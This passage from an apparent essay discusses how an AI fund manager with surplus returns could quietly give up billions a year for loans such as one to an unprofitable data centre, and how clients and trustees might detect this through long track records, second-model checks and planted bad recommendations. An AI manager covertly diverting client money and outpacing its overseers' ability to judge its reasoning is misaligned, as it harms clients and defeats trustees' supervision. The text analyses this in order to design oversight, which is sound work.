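An AI manager whose returns were high enough to create lasting slack could give up some of them every year. With 2 percentage points of slack, a $150 billion fund could give up $3 billion a year, enough for 15 loans like the one to the unprofitable data centre. Competition from rival AI managers would reduce this slack, and position limits would still cap the AI's stake in each company.

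The sign to watch for is an AI manager that stays several points ahead of its rivals, after fees, for many years. At a tracking error of 4%, it takes about seven years to tell a 3-point lead from luck. An earlier sign would be clients loosening an AI's limits on tracking error or on the size of its holdings in response to good results.

If an AI's reasoning became too complicated for people to follow, clients might accept any explanation it gave for a very large holding or a cheap loan, as long as it had a good record. Trustees have a legal duty to supervise their managers, which gives them a reason to have a different model check the work or to move the money to an index fund. But a second model is less useful if the trustees can't tell which of the two is right.

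Clients could test their own judgement by planting bad recommendations among the AI's real ones. Reviewers may reject few of the real recommendations because most of them are good. But if they also approve most of the planted ones, their review provides little protection against bad recommendations.
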